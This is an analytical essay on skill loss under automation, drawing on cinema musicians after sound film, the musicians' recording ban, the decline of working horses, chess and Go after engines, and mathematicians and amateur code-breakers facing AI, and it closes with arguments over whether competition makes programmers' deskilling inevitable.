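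Sound film quickly ended musicians' work in cinemas. About 1,300 American cinemas had sound equipment at the start of 1929, and 13,128 of 21,993 had it two years later. Owners were keen to switch because it saved them money. TIME's *Music* (1929) put the cost of a 15-piece orchestra at $46,800 a year and the cost of equipment for a large cinema at $15,500 at most, or about four months of the orchestra's wages.

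The best national figures come from a 2% tax that the American Federation of Musicians collected on its working members' income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) counted 19,780 theatre musicians who paid it in the financial year 1928–29, 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after, a loss of about half the jobs in two years.

TIME's May 1929 figure of 35,000 musicians already out of work is less reliable. Only about 22,000 had worked in cinemas in 1926, according to Allegro's *Music History* (2010), and nearly 20,000 theatre musicians were still paying the tax.

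The Depression began in the middle of this period, so sound film may not explain the whole fall. In Britain, 4,478 people were registered as unemployed musicians in June 1931, and the minister of labour told Parliament that she could not say how many had lost their work to sound film (Hansard, 1931). To separate the two causes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics studied Washington, which it believed the Depression had hurt less than other cities of its size. When a new agreement between the musicians' union and the cinema owners took effect there in October 1930, cinemas for white audiences dropped 108 of their 178 musicians, and cinemas for Black audiences dropped 21 of 23. Losses this heavy in a relatively prosperous city suggest that sound film caused most of the fall.

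A musician's chances of keeping their job depended heavily on where they worked. Washington's three largest cinemas, which also put on stage shows that still needed an orchestra, kept 61 of their 78 musicians. The neighbourhood cinemas, which showed only films, kept one of their 29 permanent musicians.

A few musicians gained from recorded sound. Hollywood studios paid players $350 to $600 a week, when the average theatre musician earned about $60. But the studios needed only 150 to 175 players a week, and TIME reported that the average unemployed musician was not good enough for the work.

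### What became of the players

The Bureau of Labor Statistics traced the Washington musicians about a year later.

| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No job, supported by family | 13 |
| No job and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

One organist went from earning $62 a week to $25 as chief usher and advertising man at a cinema, and later became assistant manager of another. A former concert master, aged 53, was working partly in a music store. A few did well, including a pianist whose existing advertising business grew by more than half once he could give it his full attention. But most of those interviewed were unhappy and hoped to return to music.

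These musicians lost their jobs while they could still play, whereas the Finnish accountants kept their jobs while their ability faded. The case is therefore strong evidence that a machine can destroy the market for a skill. The musicians' skill may have faded afterwards, since an organist who sells clothes all day gets little practice, but nobody tested them, so the case provides almost no evidence about how fast people lose a skill they stop using.

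New technology did create other work, as Autor's reply to Braverman would predict. Sound films needed more projectionists, though the large cinema chains' claim that the extra projectionists outnumbered the musicians who had lost their jobs is doubtful. Membership of the union for projectionists and stage staff grew by only about 7,700 between 1926 and 1931. In Washington the number of people in projection booths hardly changed, although 34 assistants became full operators on much better pay. In any case, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the new projectionists had not been displaced musicians.

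Radio offered musicians work they could already do. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But the 81 musicians it used in April 1931 earned an average of $63 that month, less than a theatre musician's usual weekly wage.

### "Canned music" and the recording ban

Joseph Weber, the union's president, thought the union would destroy itself if it opposed progress. Some local branches fought anyway. In 1927, musicians in St Louis won seven weeks' full pay for orchestras that no longer played. At the Strand in Akron, Ohio, the players had to sit in the pit for three hours on weekdays and six on Sundays, but played for only 15 minutes a day. These contracts protected the musicians' wages for a while but gave them almost no practice.

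The national union tried to persuade audiences that live music was better. By the end of 1928 it had raised $1.5 million, and it bought advertisements against "canned music", one of which showed a metal man ripping the strings from a harp while an angel wept. Cinema audiences did not seem to mind the loss of live music. Weekly attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, though people may have come for the talking despite the recorded music.

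Radio stations then began to replace their own musicians with records. According to Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry*, Weber complained in 1937 that barely a tenth of the country's 600 commercial stations employed any musicians. James Petrillo, who led the Chicago branch, had already persuaded local stations to destroy each record after playing it once. He became national president in 1940, and on 1 August 1942 he ordered union members to stop making records.

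The record companies kept going by releasing recordings they had stockpiled and by recording singers accompanied only by other singers. Decca gave in after 13 months, and the last large companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, followed in November 1944. The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on each record, which it would use to hire musicians for free concerts. Kraft writes that no union had previously made employers pay into a fund for workers displaced by technology.

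The fund was a real but small victory. According to *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016), it collected about $4.5 million and paid 45,000 musicians, an average of $100 each. Washington's theatre musicians had earned almost that much in a week. Recording musicians had also given up their wages for more than two years to finance work for others. *Another Take on James Petrillo* (Local 802 AFM, 2016), an article from the union's New York branch, calls Petrillo their enemy for this reason.

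Congress outlawed the arrangement in 1947. After a second ban, the union and the companies set up an independent body, the Music Performance Trust Fund, which still pays for free concerts. The fund pays people to perform, so it gives them practice as well as income, unlike a cash payment to displaced workers. However, $100 worth of performing is too little to keep anyone in practice for long.

### Sousa's prediction about amateurs

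The American bandmaster John Philip Sousa had worried about amateurs. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906), he argued that families who wanted music at home had to learn to play it, and that once a machine could supply it without effort, children would lose interest in practising. Amateurs and their teachers would eventually disappear, leaving only machines and professionals. Parents used to hire a music teacher because the neighbours had one, and Sousa expected them to start buying player pianos, which play themselves from perforated paper rolls, for the same reason.

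Sousa predicted that people would fail to learn music because they would lose the motivation. His argument would apply well to people like Fernandez, the programmer who wanted the finished program and practised only because he had to, but less well to a child who enjoys playing music.

Sousa admitted that he had a personal interest, since composers earned nothing when companies sold their tunes on rolls and records. *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* (Warfield, 2009) describes the article as part of a campaign for the copyright law of 1909. Sousa's own band also recorded heavily. His prediction may still have been right, so it needs checking against what happened.

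Piano sales did fall, but about 20 years later. *Musical Instruments Displaced*, an article from March 1929, cites official figures showing that American piano production had fallen 29% since the 1925 census. A later TIME report shows piano sales dropping from $67 million in 1927 to $38 million in 1929, mostly before the Depression. Both articles attribute the decline to radio. Sales of all musical instruments fell from $99 million to $60 million over the same two years, so families do not seem to have simply switched from pianos to other instruments.

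Falling piano sales don't necessarily mean that people played less, because a piano lasts for decades. A family that bought one in 1910 could still have been playing it every evening in 1929, perhaps more than ever. Sales can also overstate how much people played. If the totals include player pianos, some of the instruments bought in the early 1920s needed no pianist, and the later fall may partly reflect families replacing player pianos with other machines.

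Figures on music teachers are also hard to interpret, because the Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940* counts them together with musicians. The combined total was 139,112 in 1910, 130,165 in 1920 and 165,044 in 1930. Relative to population, it fell from about 151 per 100,000 people in 1910 to 123 in 1920, then partly recovered to 134 in 1930. Only the early fall fits Sousa's prediction. But cinemas were hiring players for much of the 1920s, which could have hidden a decline in teaching. The 1930 total may also include people who still called themselves musicians after losing their jobs.

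No regular survey of whether people play an instrument goes back to 1906, so the change in amateur playing since then cannot be measured directly. Amateurs did not disappear, so the strong form of Sousa's claim was wrong. Appiah's milder claim, that the gramophone led amateur pianists to stop playing at home, is plausible and fits the piano sales, but sales figures cannot show how many stopped or whether the gramophone was the reason.

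### Learning from records

Jazz musicians soon disproved another of Sousa's beliefs, that only a living performer could teach. He could not imagine a phonograph inspiring a young Mozart to acquire technical skill. Much of what matters in jazz, such as the exact timing of a note, is hard to write down, but a learner could replay a record until they could copy it. The cornettist Bix Beiderbecke taught himself as a teenager in Iowa by playing along with records of the Original Dixieland Jazz Band.

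Beiderbecke still had to play the cornet himself. A record can replace practice for a listener or guide it for a learner, much as the Turkish students could get answers from a chatbot or hints from a tutor. The device did not determine which happened. Beiderbecke wanted to be able to play, and hearing the finished solo was not enough for him.

Records also changed how professionals played. In *Performing Music in the Age of Recording* (2004), the historian Robert Philip compares early recordings of classical music with later ones. Players in the early twentieth century slid audibly between notes, varied the tempo freely and were often not quite together. Later players are more precise and sound more alike. Recording let musicians hear their own playing as an audience heard it for the first time. It also repeated a wrong note at every playing, when a concert audience would have forgotten it.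 Once engineers could cut together the best parts of several attempts, listeners came to expect the same accuracy on stage. Students, who had mostly copied a local teacher, could now imitate the same few famous performers wherever they lived.

The musicologist Mark Katz argues in *Capturing Sound* (2004) that recording encouraged violinists to use more vibrato, a slight wavering of pitch. They once used it mainly as an ornament, but by the 1920s they used it almost all the time. In Katz's view, vibrato helped the violin register on early equipment, covered small errors of pitch and gave character to a player whom listeners could not see. Fashion may explain some of the change, since other violinists admired and copied Fritz Kreisler, who used a lot of vibrato. But many of them knew his playing from records, so the two explanations overlap.

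These changes also had drawbacks. A player who avoids risks because a recorded mistake is permanent may become more accurate but less interesting, and Philip regrets losing some of the earlier variety. People who say that music improved after recording usually mean that playing became more accurate, which is the easiest quality to judge.

The loss of jobs may also explain part of the rise in standards. Suppose 100 professional players have skill scores from 1 to 100, so their average is 50.5. If only the best ten keep their jobs, the average rises to 95.5, although nobody plays better than before. Something like this happened in symphony orchestras. In 1926 their managers could hardly persuade a good player to change jobs, and by 1929 they had 20 applicants for every vacancy. A shrinking profession can therefore look more skilled even as fewer skilled people practice it. Similarly, a software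 firm that stops hiring juniors may report better programmers even if none of them has improved.

### When the machine also makes the music

Petrillo complained that in no other trade "does the workman create the machine which destroys him". Musicians had to play on the records that replaced them, whereas icemen had not built the refrigerator. This part of the comparison with AI holds up well, because companies train music generators on existing recordings and coding agents on code that programmers wrote.

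Recording replaced repeat performances, but musicians still had to perform new music. If 10,000 cinemas each employ five players, for example, they need 50,000 musicians. If an orchestra of 50 records the music instead, the cinemas need no players, but each new film still needs the orchestra. Services such as Suno and Udio can now produce a new song, with voices and instruments, from a written description. A film-maker who is satisfied with the result doesn't need the studio orchestra either.

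So far there is more evidence about the amount of AI music than about its effect on musicians. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34% of all new tracks delivered to it. Earlier that year it had estimated that such tracks accounted for about 0.5% of listening, and that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent, made by bots to collect royalties.

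But streaming figures could miss much of the harm. A composer of background music for advertisements, for example, may lose a commission to an AI track that never appears on Deezer. A study for CISAC, an international body of songwriters' collecting societies, projected in December 2024 that AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. Neither this projection nor Deezer's data counts musicians who have lost work, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics was able to do in 1931 using the union's tax records.

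The difference between repeating existing work and making new work matters even more for programmers. Anyone has long been able to copy a finished program almost effortlessly, so programmers have always been like a studio orchestra, which records a piece once for everybody to use. Easy copying did them little harm because people kept wanting programs that did not exist yet, but coding agents can write those new programs. The survival of music after the gramophone is therefore weak evidence that programming skill will survive coding agents, because the musicians who kept their jobs were mostly doing work the gramophone could not do.

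## Horses, chess and hand-written code: crafts that survive as hobbies

Programmers might keep their skill even if agents took over all the paid coding, because people often go on doing for pleasure what others once did for a living. Amateurs still play the piano, and plenty of Americans still ride horses. People often cite the horse in debates about AI, but they use it to make two different arguments, and only one is about deskilling.

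### The horse as worker and the rider as worker

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1983. He wrote that tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming, and that the role of human labour was bound to diminish in the same way. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee took up the comparison in Foreign Affairs in 2015, but they thought people had advantages over horses because people can vote, own the machines and offer company that other people want.

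Andy Jones is gloomier in *Horses* (2025). Jones was one of the first researchers at Anthropic. In 2024, a few long-serving staff there answered about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. That December, Claude became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions Jones used to get had disappeared.

The analogy with horses is about replacement. A farm horse in 1950 could pull a plough as well as one in 1915, but a tractor did the work more cheaply. Cinema musicians in 1930 were in much the same position, since they could still play when the cinemas stopped paying them.

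In the other argument, the worker corresponds to the horse's driver. In 1900, someone who delivered coal had to know how to manage a horse. Motor vehicles removed the need, so most people lost the skill or never learned it, but those who liked horses went on riding. If the same happens with programming, few programmers will have to write code by hand, but those who enjoy it will still do it.

It is easy to confuse arguments about whether paid work will survive with arguments about whether skills will. Many people still ride horses for pleasure, but that does not help a programmer who needs a salary. Nor does the disappearance of most working horses show that people will forget how to do skilled work.

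### How fast the horses disappeared

The official figures do not support Jones's claim that 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) reproduces a series that peaks at 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915. The table shows how the number changed after that, with the last two columns calculated from the counts.

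| Year | Horses and mules | Lost since the previous row | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | | |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 6.3 million | 25% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 5.0 million | 26% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 6.3 million | 45% |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 4.5 million | 59% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number fell by 60%. It took the 45 years from 1915 to 1960 to fall by 88%.

The 1920 figure matches the farm count in the US Department of Agriculture bulletin *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), so it covers only animals on farms. Another 1.7 million horses lived elsewhere, mostly in towns, but including them would not make the claim correct. Even if all of them had still been there in 1930 and none in 1950, the fall would have been 63%.

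Jones also says that there were 25 million horses in 1920 and that 93% of them were gone not long after. The 25 million must include mules, since TIME gives 21.5 million for horses alone. A 93% fall would have left 1.75 million animals, but the count in USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products* was still a little under 3 million in 1959.

The error matters because Jones uses the horses to suggest how much time people have, and hopes we will get the same two decades, when the horses actually got more than four. The number of horses also fell quite evenly, by about five or six million a decade, which doesn't fit the claim that steady progress in engines led to a sudden collapse.

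Cost partly explains why tractors were slow to replace horses and mules. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study in the South in which tractors cut operating costs for some tasks by up to half. But farmers with only a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually could not afford a tractor and its implements, so they kept their mules. A programmer can start using an agent without a large purchase, so agents could spread much faster than tractors did.

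Jones's argument is stronger when applied to individual tasks. The number of horses kept away from farms fell by 46% between 1910 and 1920, while the number on farms hardly changed. A man who drove a delivery wagon in Chicago may have had to find other work twenty years before a ploughman in Georgia did. The questions from new staff at Anthropic disappeared in six months, though answering them was only part of Jones's job.

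### Teamsters, farriers and riders

Teamsters drove horse-drawn wagons for a living. The American union they formed in 1903 still has their name, although its members moved to trucks. A driver who switched still dealt with roads, loads and customers, but stopped practising how to harness a team and keep it calm. The union's history does not show how many wagon drivers switched and how many lost their work to younger men who could already drive a truck.

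American Horse Publications' *Results from the 2023 National Equine Economic Impact Study Released* names farriers, who shoe horses, alongside breeders, trainers and vets as people the horse industry still employs, although Autor lists farriery among the trades that are now antiquated or automated. If demand for shoeing followed the number of animals, it would now be about a quarter of what it was in 1915. Farriers once served people who worked their horses, and now serve people who mostly keep them for sport or company. A hobby can therefore support a small paid trade, as long as hobbyists need the trade's services.

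The herd recovered after 1960, but nobody knows by how much. An industry survey estimated 9.2 million horses in 2003, Kilby reports, while a farm census the year before found 3.75 million horses, mules and donkeys. The farm census left out people who keep a horse or two on a few acres, as did the low counts around 1960. The industry survey comes from the American Horse Council, a lobbying organisation that benefits from a large number. The council's own estimates have since fallen, to 7.2 million in 2017 and 6.65 million in its *Economic impact study* (2023).

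That is still a lot of horses, but only 1.7% of households owned one in a 2001 survey that Kilby describes. The hobby also did not preserve everything that people used to do with horses. The American Horse Council Foundation's *Economic Impact Report 2023* (2023) illustrates this by contrasting mules and donkeys, which people kept for work, with Thoroughbreds, which they breed for racing. Farms had 5.4 million mules in 1920, but the 2002 farm census found only about 105,000 mules and donkeys together.

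Ploughing with a team of animals declined even among the farmers who still did it. By 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year, according to Csorba. The skill survives best among the Amish, many of whom still farm with horses because their communities restrict tractors, and who therefore practise it every season as part of their work. They would be more useful than champion show jumpers if the country needed to plough with animals again.

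### The assumptions in the hobby argument

Set out in full, the argument that a craft will survive as a hobby goes like this:

1. People enjoy the craft for its own sake.
2. People who enjoy a craft keep practising it when they no longer have to.
3. People who practise a craft keep the skill.
4. So the skill survives after machines take over the work.

Each step can fail. People may have enjoyed the result more than the process, as Fernandez did with his programs. Those who did enjoy the process may have less time for it than they expect. And the skill they practise at weekends may differ from the one the job required, as riding differs from ploughing.

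The conclusion is also vague about how much skill has to survive. One measure is the amount of practice that people do between them:

total practice = number of people × share who keep practising × hours each

Suppose 1,000 programmers each write code by hand for 20 hours a week, or 20,000 hours in total. Agents then take over their work, and 150 of them keep coding by hand for fun, for four hours a week each. That adds up to 600 hours a week, or 3% of the old total. The craft has survived in the sense that anyone who wants to learn it can find a teacher. But if a firm needs someone to repair a system while its agent is down, 85% of its programmers are out of practice, and the other 15% have been practising on games.

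The numbers are invented, and a little practice may preserve much of a skill, as it seemed to for the airline pilots who flew by hand. But the example illustrates how people can still practise a skill that a profession has mostly lost.

### Chess and Go

Chess is the best evidence for the hobby argument. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat anyone. People kept playing. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 200 million registered accounts in 2025, though some of those accounts may be inactive.

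Jones uses chess for a different purpose, as another case in which machines overtook their rivals suddenly. He says that programs improved by 50 Elo points a year (Elo is the usual rating scale), so that a grandmaster who would have won 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% ten years later. The Elo formula gives a player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

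expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Here *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A score of 90% needs a lead of about 382 points, so going from 90% to 10% means a swing of about 763, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. That is short compared with a career, but we can't infer from the machines' rate of improvement whether people became worse at chess.

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Shin and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 with the moves an AI would have chosen. After AI overtook the best players, the quality of human moves rose and players tried more new ideas. They could not consult an AI during their games, so their unassisted play had improved.

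In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues studied about 750,000 moves from before and after the release of a strong Go program. They found that professionals made fewer and smaller mistakes after the release. Younger players improved most, and the gains were largest early in the game. Professionals can memorise openings at home, so some of the improvement may be better recall of what the machine recommends rather than better judgment in unfamiliar positions.

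In a chess experiment published in 2025, Schut and colleagues picked out ideas that DeepMind's AlphaZero program used and human players did not, and showed examples to four top grandmasters. All four then did better on new positions that called for the same ideas. Four players are too few to prove much, and they might have improved a little just by solving more puzzles, but the result suggests that experts can learn ideas from an engine, as well as specific moves.

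Chess players practised against engines stronger than themselves and got better, while the Finnish accountants lost skill. The main reason is probably that players can't use an engine during a game. Those who study with one still have to play without it in weekly tournaments, and the results change their public ratings. The accountants' employers saw only their assisted work.

Chess spectators pay to watch two people compete, not to obtain good moves, so a machine that plays better does not replace the players. But a company that needs payroll software has no interest in watching a programmer write it. Because people pay to watch, top players can make a living from chess, as jockeys can from horse racing, and this gives the game full-time experts that most hobbies lack.

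Even so, some people lost heart. Lee retired in 2019, explaining that he could no longer be the best because there was now an opponent nobody could beat. His retirement did the game little harm, but it suggests that a craft can thrive while the people who cared most about being first find it harder to enjoy.

### Writing code by hand for pleasure

In *Coding Without AI Will Become a Hobby* (2026), Daneshvar applies the hobby argument to programming and imagines parties where people pick a small project and build it without AI, asking one another for help when they get stuck. They would do it because, in Daneshvar's view, solving the problem yourself feels good, while with an agent "there's nothing left at the end". Daneshvar compares them to people who grind their own coffee beans even though a machine can make a cup faster.

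This plausibly explains why some people will keep coding by hand. Daneshvar also argues that hand-written code is better, because the person who wrote it understands every line, can keep it simple and can fix it when it breaks. If that were true of large commercial systems, firms would pay for it and coding by hand would not be a hobby. The claim is more believable for a program small enough for one person to understand fully, which is also the kind that people would write at a party.

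That limits the hobby's value as a fallback. Suppose a programmer writes small games by hand every Saturday, and one Monday the agent that maintains an airline's booking system stops working. The programmer can still read code and reason about a fault, which is far better than nothing. But the booking system has two million lines of agent-written code, compared with 400 lines in Saturday's game. Finding a way around a huge program that somebody else wrote is a separate skill, and few people would practise it for fun.

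The essay is more persuasive about people who already know how to code than about beginners. "Coding used to feel like that," Daneshvar writes of the pleasure of getting stuck and working it out. Experienced programmers remember that pleasure because they once had to solve problems themselves. Someone who starts with an agent would have to put up with weeks of frustration for a pleasure they have only heard about. Children get past the same difficulty in chess, but they have clubs, opponents at their own level and a game they can enjoy on the first day.

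Experienced programmers may not all keep writing code by hand either. The engineer in The New Atlantis tried a coding test partly for fun and soon gave up, and many of METR's developers avoided doing paid tasks without AI. Contests that ban AI might help by giving people a reason to practise and a public score, as chess tournaments do. Nobody has counted how many programmers who use agents at work write code by hand at home.

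### Mathematicians and the comparison with chess

Mathematicians have argued more than programmers about whether people will keep practising their craft once machines can do it, perhaps because so many of them chose the subject for pleasure. Baker wrote *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* in September 2026, just after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. He expects AI to become at least as creative as the best mathematicians, but he thinks people will go on doing mathematics for the same reason that they "still play chess and watch Jeopardy!"

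In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak also points out that chess is thriving, but he distinguishes the hobby from the profession. Recreational and competitive mathematics can set their own rules. Some mathematicians have proposed that their field do without AI, but Barak does not think an academic field can, because other people rely on its results. An engineer who needs a theorem will not wait ten years for a human proof. He notes that even chess players did not reject engines altogether.

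According to Barak's history, states have paid people to do pure research only since about the seventeenth century. Before then, and sometimes afterwards, mathematicians lived on patronage or had other jobs. Fermat, for example, was a lawyer. A gifted amateur can evidently do very deep work, but a handful of amateurs would not maintain the many specialised branches that salaried mathematicians do now.

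Other mathematicians doubt that competition can keep human research skills alive as it has in chess. Tournament officials can enforce a ban on engines by watching the players, but nobody can watch a mathematician at home. If people compete to solve open problems, some will secretly use AI, and a solution will no longer be evidence of its author's ability.

Whether mathematics survives as a hobby depends largely on which part of it people enjoy. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, an article in Understanding AI, draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in Philadelphia in July 2026. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" at mathematics very soon. Yu Deng, who also won a Fields Medal at the congress, thinks that AI will help mathematicians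 rather than replace them, and that the joy of the subject will not change.

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto has made the most detailed case that mathematicians would still enjoy mathematics if machines could do the proofs. He imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with guides who can find and explain any of them. He says mathematicians would stay in such a library, asking questions and working until they understood the answers. If they enjoy understanding mathematics, AI gives them more to enjoy.

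But the people in Litt's library know what to ask because they trained for years on problems that nobody would solve for them. AI can now solve the problems that supervisors once gave to graduate students, and the mathematician Josephine Yu, whom Baker quotes, worries that it is "burning the ladders for the next generation". Litt himself told The Washington Post, in *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, that human expertise in mathematics might be "totally lost", although he thinks this unlikely.

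Professionals may leave a field when someone else solves its problems. In the 1970s, William Thurston proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, so quickly that other mathematicians left the area and it died out. Understanding AI describes a 1994 essay in which Thurston blamed himself for proving theorems without getting the ideas across. He concluded that people want "personal understanding" as well as answers, so better explanations might have kept the other mathematicians in the field.

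AI's recent results have not always had this effect. In summer 2026 OpenAI published an example of a mathematical object called a non-sofic group, which connected earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom. The Washington Post reports that the two quickly wrote a paper that simplified the result and built on it. They learned from the machine's answer much as a chess player learns from an engine's move, though they were also the experts best placed to do so.

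Teaching gives mathematics a protection that most crafts lack. Baker writes that universities employ mathematicians largely because undergraduates take mathematics courses, and he hopes this will continue. Universities would then still pay people to know the subject, even if nobody paid them to find new theorems. But teaching might preserve textbook knowledge more than the ability to work for three years on a problem with no known answer.

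### Code-breakers who ran out of problems

Historical code-breaking was a hobby before AI arrived. A small community of amateurs worked on old encrypted letters that historians had no time for, and Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, kept an online list of the unsolved ones. These people had no deadlines and no employer pushing them to use AI, so if enjoyment protects a skill, it should protect theirs.

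Tomokiyo told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the problems on the list since mid-September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings'* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes another success, the solution of German radio messages from a well-known list of 50 unsolved ciphers.

When a model breaks a code, the human contribution can be very small. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account in which Carter Leffer asked OpenAI's model to try to break any of the unbroken messages on a website. The model picked the most promising one, guessed that a place name appeared in it twice, wrote software to simulate the German Enigma machine and found the key. A skilled code-breaker's work consists largely of choices like which message to attack and which words to guess.

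Tomokiyo is excited that people can finally read these messages, but has "mixed feelings" because the AI seemed to decipher them so easily. A fellow code-breaker told him, "I feel useless." Historians have less to regret because they wanted to know what the letters said.

Carter Church, an AI engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, and felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement". He needed to learn very little about code-breaking and gained almost no skill in it, which is a problem for the argument that hobbyists keep a craft's skills alive. AI could bring many more people like him into the hobby, so that it grew while fewer of its members could break a cipher alone.

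Church did ask Tomokiyo to verify the solution, so the old skill was still useful for checking. How much a solution needs checking depends on its length. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that a short message can have several sensible readings under different keys, and that the length at which only one is likely to remain is roughly

letters needed ≈ log₂(number of possible keys) ÷ redundancy per letter

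Redundancy measures how predictable a language is, and for English it is about 3.2 bits a letter. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 2⁸⁸ keys, so around 28 letters are enough to identify the key. More complicated ciphers need more text. The Napoleonic letter ran to two dozen lines, and a wrong key is very unlikely to produce that many lines of plausible troop positions.

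Solutions to shorter ciphers are less reliable. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 solved a two-line, 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, but within hours a reader of his blog had linked to a document that disputes the solution. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) also raises the question of how reliable such results are. Experienced code-breakers are the obvious people to judge them, if enough keep practising.

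Chess players can always start a new game, but an old letter can be read for the first time only once. Daneshvar's coders are closer to the chess players, since they can enjoy writing the same small game that thousands of others have written. Research mathematicians are closer to the code-breakers, though they can invent new problems, whereas the number of letters from Napoleon is fixed.

Code-breakers could set ciphers for one another, or solve old ones by hand without looking up the answer, as people do with crosswords. That would exercise much of the same skill, but it is too early to know whether people who hoped to read a lost letter will find it worth doing. Tomokiyo says some tough problems may stay unsolved for years because there is little related material to help an AI. These are probably too hard for a beginner to learn on.

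## Whether the erosion of skill is inevitable

People who write code or break ciphers for fun can stop using AI whenever they like, but professionals have employers and rivals, and some people think this makes the loss of their skills inevitable. A reader commenting on Cal Newport's *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* argued that agents give each programmer an advantage over colleagues, so programmers have "no choice but to use them" and all end up less skilled. The reader thought only worldwide coordination could prevent this, and did not expect that coordination to happen.

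The full argument has four premises:

1. Skills that people do not use decline.
2. Competition pushes everyone to delegate whatever a tool does faster.
3. People get no practice from work they delegate.
4. Nobody will pay for practice that the work no longer provides.

If all four hold without exception, professionals will lose every skill that a tool can replace.

### Unused skills decline

The evidence that skills erode is strong for people who stop doing a task completely, but professionals who delegate a task seldom stop doing it completely. Airline pilots in a simulator study flew fairly well by hand despite little practice, and experienced doctors in a Norwegian colonoscopy trial found about as many polyps after months of using AI as they had before.

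A defender of the premise can answer that the doctors and the pilots both kept doing much of the task. The doctors still steered the camera and watched the screen, whereas a programmer who describes a bug and accepts the agent's fix does far less of the original work. The pilots also did badly at navigating without the computer, which none of them had practised.

The premise therefore holds for skills that people stop using, but it leaves open how much use is enough to keep a skill. If one day a month is enough, a programmer has to spend about 5% of their working time coding by hand. If it takes one day a week, that rises to 20%, which few employers would accept.

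### Competition and who gains from it

Newport, a computer scientist, wrote his essay after Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, described how he works. Cherny runs five copies of the agent at once. One might run tests while another restructures old code and a third writes documentation. He moves between them, giving instructions and checking results.

Newport applies Braverman's theory to this way of working. He argues that managing agents takes much less skill than writing good code, so if it becomes the whole job, there will be fewer programmers and they will earn less. Customers would get less stable software. Only the technology companies would clearly gain, because staff are one of their biggest costs. Newport adds that Cherny probably owns a lot of Anthropic stock.

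Companies that sell agents have another reason to welcome deskilling, since customers who can't work without a tool have to keep subscribing to it. A programmer's skill limits what the seller can charge. If a programmer who earns $100 an hour can do a job by hand in 10 hours, an employer has no reason to pay more than $1,000 for an agent to do it. If the programmer is out of practice and would need 20 hours, the limit rises to $2,000. Competition between sellers should keep the actual price well below either figure, so this effect matters most if one company dominates the market.

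Newport may underestimate how much skill the new job takes. One of his readers said that anyone who thinks it is easy to specify a maintainable application should try it for a couple of days. The reader expected people who can direct dozens of agents well to earn more than programmers do now.

Employers also bear costs when the tools fail. Another reader pointed out that the engineers who support customers are usually a separate group from the developers, and would have to study the agent's code in depth before they could help anyone. The Finnish accounting firm had to pay consultants to trace its errors. An employer therefore gains from paying for practice if

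yearly cost of practice < chance of a serious failure in a year × loss that practised staff would prevent

Suppose a company employs 100 programmers at $200,000 each and has them spend 2% of their time coding by hand to maintain their skills, which costs $400,000 a year. If it expects one serious failure every ten years, the hand coding pays for itself only if those skills save the company more than $4 million per failure.

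Some companies would pass this test, so employers do not always gain from deskilled programmers. But they may still fund too little practice. Skipping it saves money every year, while the resulting failure may come after the responsible manager has left, as in the augmentation trap. Employers also have less reason to count losses that fall on their customers. And if a company's rivals use the same agent, an outage hits all of them, so none loses customers to the others.

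Competition can also pressure people to use AI when no manager is pushing them to. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), one mathematician would "strongly prefer to never use AI in math" but feels pressure to use it because others are speeding up their research. They would strictly follow a field-wide agreement on AI, and might use it even less than the agreement allowed. Such an agreement could remove the pressure on people like this even if AI stayed just as fast.

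In *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Max Weinreich uses the word "determinism" for the belief that mathematicians must use AI to stay current. He argues that mathematicians govern their own field and can change what it rewards. Some already refuse to use AI. In *Where I stand on AI*, the mathematics professor Vladimir Lazić pledges not to use it in his research and urges his coauthors to do the same. But an established professor risks less by refusing than a mathematician looking for a first job.

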